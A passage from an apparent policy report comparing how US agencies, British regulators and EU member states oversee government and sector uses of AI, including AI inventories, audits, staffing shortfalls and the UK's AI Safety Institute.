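FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found a mixture of compliance, delay and reclassification (FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs most of the high-impact uses, completed all nine answers for 90 of them, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Energy reclassified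 its two high-impact uses in operation, both Microsoft Copilot products, which exempted them from the safeguards. The new label may have been right for general office software. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Homeland Security had posted no update.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. It listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and now answered most of the questions about safeguards. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* shows that several changes made the list less informative. Customs and Border Protection removed a mobile identity tool for travellers from the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads licence plates back to "pilot" and deleted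 its answers too. ICE also listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The public list had shown that tool as still in development for months after officers began to use it.

The department also corrected itself in the other direction. It raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and reported that it had retired a system that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. Outsiders could notice all of this only because the department has to publish a list and they could compare two versions.

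An agency's AI inventory can be complete and still reveal little. In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app ICE officers use to identify people by photographing them. Asked about monitoring for harm, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. In the same entry, it disclosed that ICE does not test or evaluate the face-matching models, which belong to another agency.

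### Inside the tax agency

Auditors learned more when they went into one agency and interviewed its staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. More than half were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research.

GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the entries in the IRS's list of AI uses. Over a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. One entry described a tool built to choose tax returns for research, which two other units now used to choose taxpayers for audit. The IRS saw no need for separate entries because the purposes were similar. But the tool now helps decide whom the agency investigates, and the list does not show when that change happened.

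Other uses were missing entirely. The IRS had not listed the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials in charge of the contract did not know the company used any. Its criminal investigators had left out tools that gather online information to build cases, partly because they thought the rules did not clearly cover commercial products. The agency had thousands of contract documents that nobody had searched for AI.

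The IRS had a central AI team that checked entries for quality in 2024. The team suspended those checks in early 2025 after staff cuts, and in May it was accepting entries with little more than a name and a contact. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, which is reasonable. But like Te Puni Kōkiri in New Zealand, the team dropped the checking while it kept up the work that had a deadline. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

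The Small Business Administration published no list until March 2026. Its officials could not explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had kept records, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report issued in May. In September the agency's inspector general was still asking for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). A central office can also be short of staff. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

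Staff cuts affect the decisions as well as the reporting. In October 2026 an information technology manager at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable", saying his department no longer had the resources (Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with tightly limited access and continuous monitoring. This was one official's view, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed with him at the same event. If departments follow him, the inventory has no question that would record the change.

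### Britain asks its regulators

British governments have held since 2018 that existing regulators are best placed to judge how AI affects their own sectors, according to *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. In March 2023 the government set out five principles for regulators: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress". The last is closest to human influence, since it means that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. The principles had no legal force, and regulators were to apply them using their existing powers, while a central team in the science and technology department watched for risks that no single regulator covered.

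The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that July that some fields had no regulator to do this. For example, no single body oversees how employers choose staff. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million between them to build their skills, which the House of Commons science committee judged clearly insufficient that May. Shared equally among ten regulators, it would pay for perhaps ten specialists each for a year.

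The government was also slow to record its own uses of AI and similar tools. Central departments have had to publish these records since early 2024, but the Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 by January 2025, fewer than many individual American agencies had published.

Britain still has no general AI law. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, did not include an AI bill (Lewis Silkin (2026)). The law firm Stevens & Bolton described the British approach as "piecemeal". A private member's bill from March 2025 would have created an AI Authority to work with the regulators, but it never got past its first reading in the House of Lords (RPC's *Part 1*). When the Lords debated AI regulation on June 4, 2026, ministers pointed instead to their Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including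 AI, under temporarily relaxed rules (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

That bill may make the shared principles harder to maintain. It would strengthen the duty of some regulators, such as the Health and Safety Executive, to consider economic growth (Osborne Clarke). These regulators would then have a legal duty to promote growth but only guidance on contestability, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests they would favour growth when dividing their time. The government argues that regulation and growth do not conflict. Where that is true, as when clear rules make hospitals more willing to buy a tool, the stronger duty could help.

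Coordination depends largely on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance exchange views. Lewis Silkin wrote in March 2026 that the forum had become so important because Britain was "still in testing mode". But the forum cannot give its members orders, and many regulators do not belong to it.

### Where a sector regulator knows best

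The strongest case for dividing the work comes from finance. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of how financial firms use AI and how far it makes decisions by itself. Three quarters of the firms already used AI. They said that 55 percent of their uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because it came from a supplier.

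No American agency has to answer a question like that about its own AI. The regulators could ask it because they knew the firms, already collected data from them and understood what a credit decision involves. A new AI agency would have needed time to develop all this. But the firms report the answers themselves, and an insurer whose only reviewer approves everything could truthfully say its system was not fully autonomous.

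The same two regulators knew about the problem but, according to the Commons Treasury Committee, did not act quickly. In January 2026 the committee accused them and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers to serious harm, and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-related shock.

Medicine is the other field where dividing oversight has worked fairly well. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI and publishes a list of them. It did not need a new mission for this, because it already reviewed whether devices were safe and effective before doctors could use them. This fits the idea that agencies take up a concern when it helps with their main job. But a device regulator does not normally track how often radiologists overrule a scan-reading program, or whether they could still read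 the scans without it.

### What a specialised institute adds

A bank supervisor can see how a lender uses a model, but it probably lacks the staff to find out what the model can do. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 partly to find out what models can do. It hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and tests models for skills such as hacking, for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and for behaviour that could let a model escape human control. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some of them before release.

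If the work were divided, the bank supervisor, the media regulator and the health department would each need a laboratory to test the same few models. A single institute can test them once and share the results with all of them. It can also study questions outside every regulator's remit, such as people's relationships with AI, which are one of the things Kulveit and colleagues want measured. In a survey the institute published in December 2025, a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

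The institute has weaknesses of its own. It has no legal power to make companies hand over a model, so its access depends on agreements with them. Ministers promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 but have not introduced one. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That change needed no vote in Parliament, which shows how easily a government can narrow what a dedicated unit looks at.

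### Three European arrangements

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, let each member state choose the authorities that would enforce it and set a deadline of August 2, 2025, which many missed. Three countries made different choices.

| Country | Arrangement | Timing | Resources and published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | A new dedicated agency, AESIA, based in A Coruña | Legal basis in August 2023, began work in June 2024 | Planned staff of about 80; guidance for companies, drawn from a trial with volunteer firms |
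| Ireland | Fifteen existing bodies, with a central AI office | Bodies named in September 2025; office planned for August 2026 | The existing bodies' own staff |
| Netherlands | The data protection authority, with a unit that coordinates oversight of algorithms | Unit began work in January 2023 | Budget planned to rise from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million in 2026; regular public reports on AI risks |

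Spain and Ireland differ less in practice than they appear to. Spain's draft law of March 2025 left AI in the courts to the judiciary's governing council, AI that affects elections to the electoral board, and some uses of biometric data to the data protection agency. The EU AI Act generally makes financial supervisors responsible for overseeing AI in banks. So Spain combines a central agency with existing bodies, and Ireland will too if its central office gets enough staff and authority to do more than pass messages between fifteen bodies.

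The Dutch unit has produced the monitoring most relevant to human influence. The government created it before the Act, after a scandal in which the tax authority, partly relying on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the unit tested four chatbots that people might ask for voting advice. More than half of the time, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the views of the voter described to them. The test did not measure how many people followed the advice. A media regulator and the electoral authorities might each have left such a test to the other, but the unit had a general brief to look for risks from algorithms and so had no reason to do so.

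Most of the Act's provisions are still untested. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use these systems to assign a competent person to do so. The deadline for these rules has moved from August 2026 to late 2027 (Mondaq). The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*). The EU faces the same difficulty as the American agencies, because the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. A company that claims this exemption must at least document its reasons, which Homeland Security did not always do.

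In the EU, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand information about them, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute lacks such legal powers. But national authorities oversee most of what banks, employers and ministries do with the models, and the Act's high-risk list has gaps. It covers insurers only when they use AI to assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance, so the imaginary insurer with one reviewer for 100,000 car and home claims would not have to meet the rules on human oversight.
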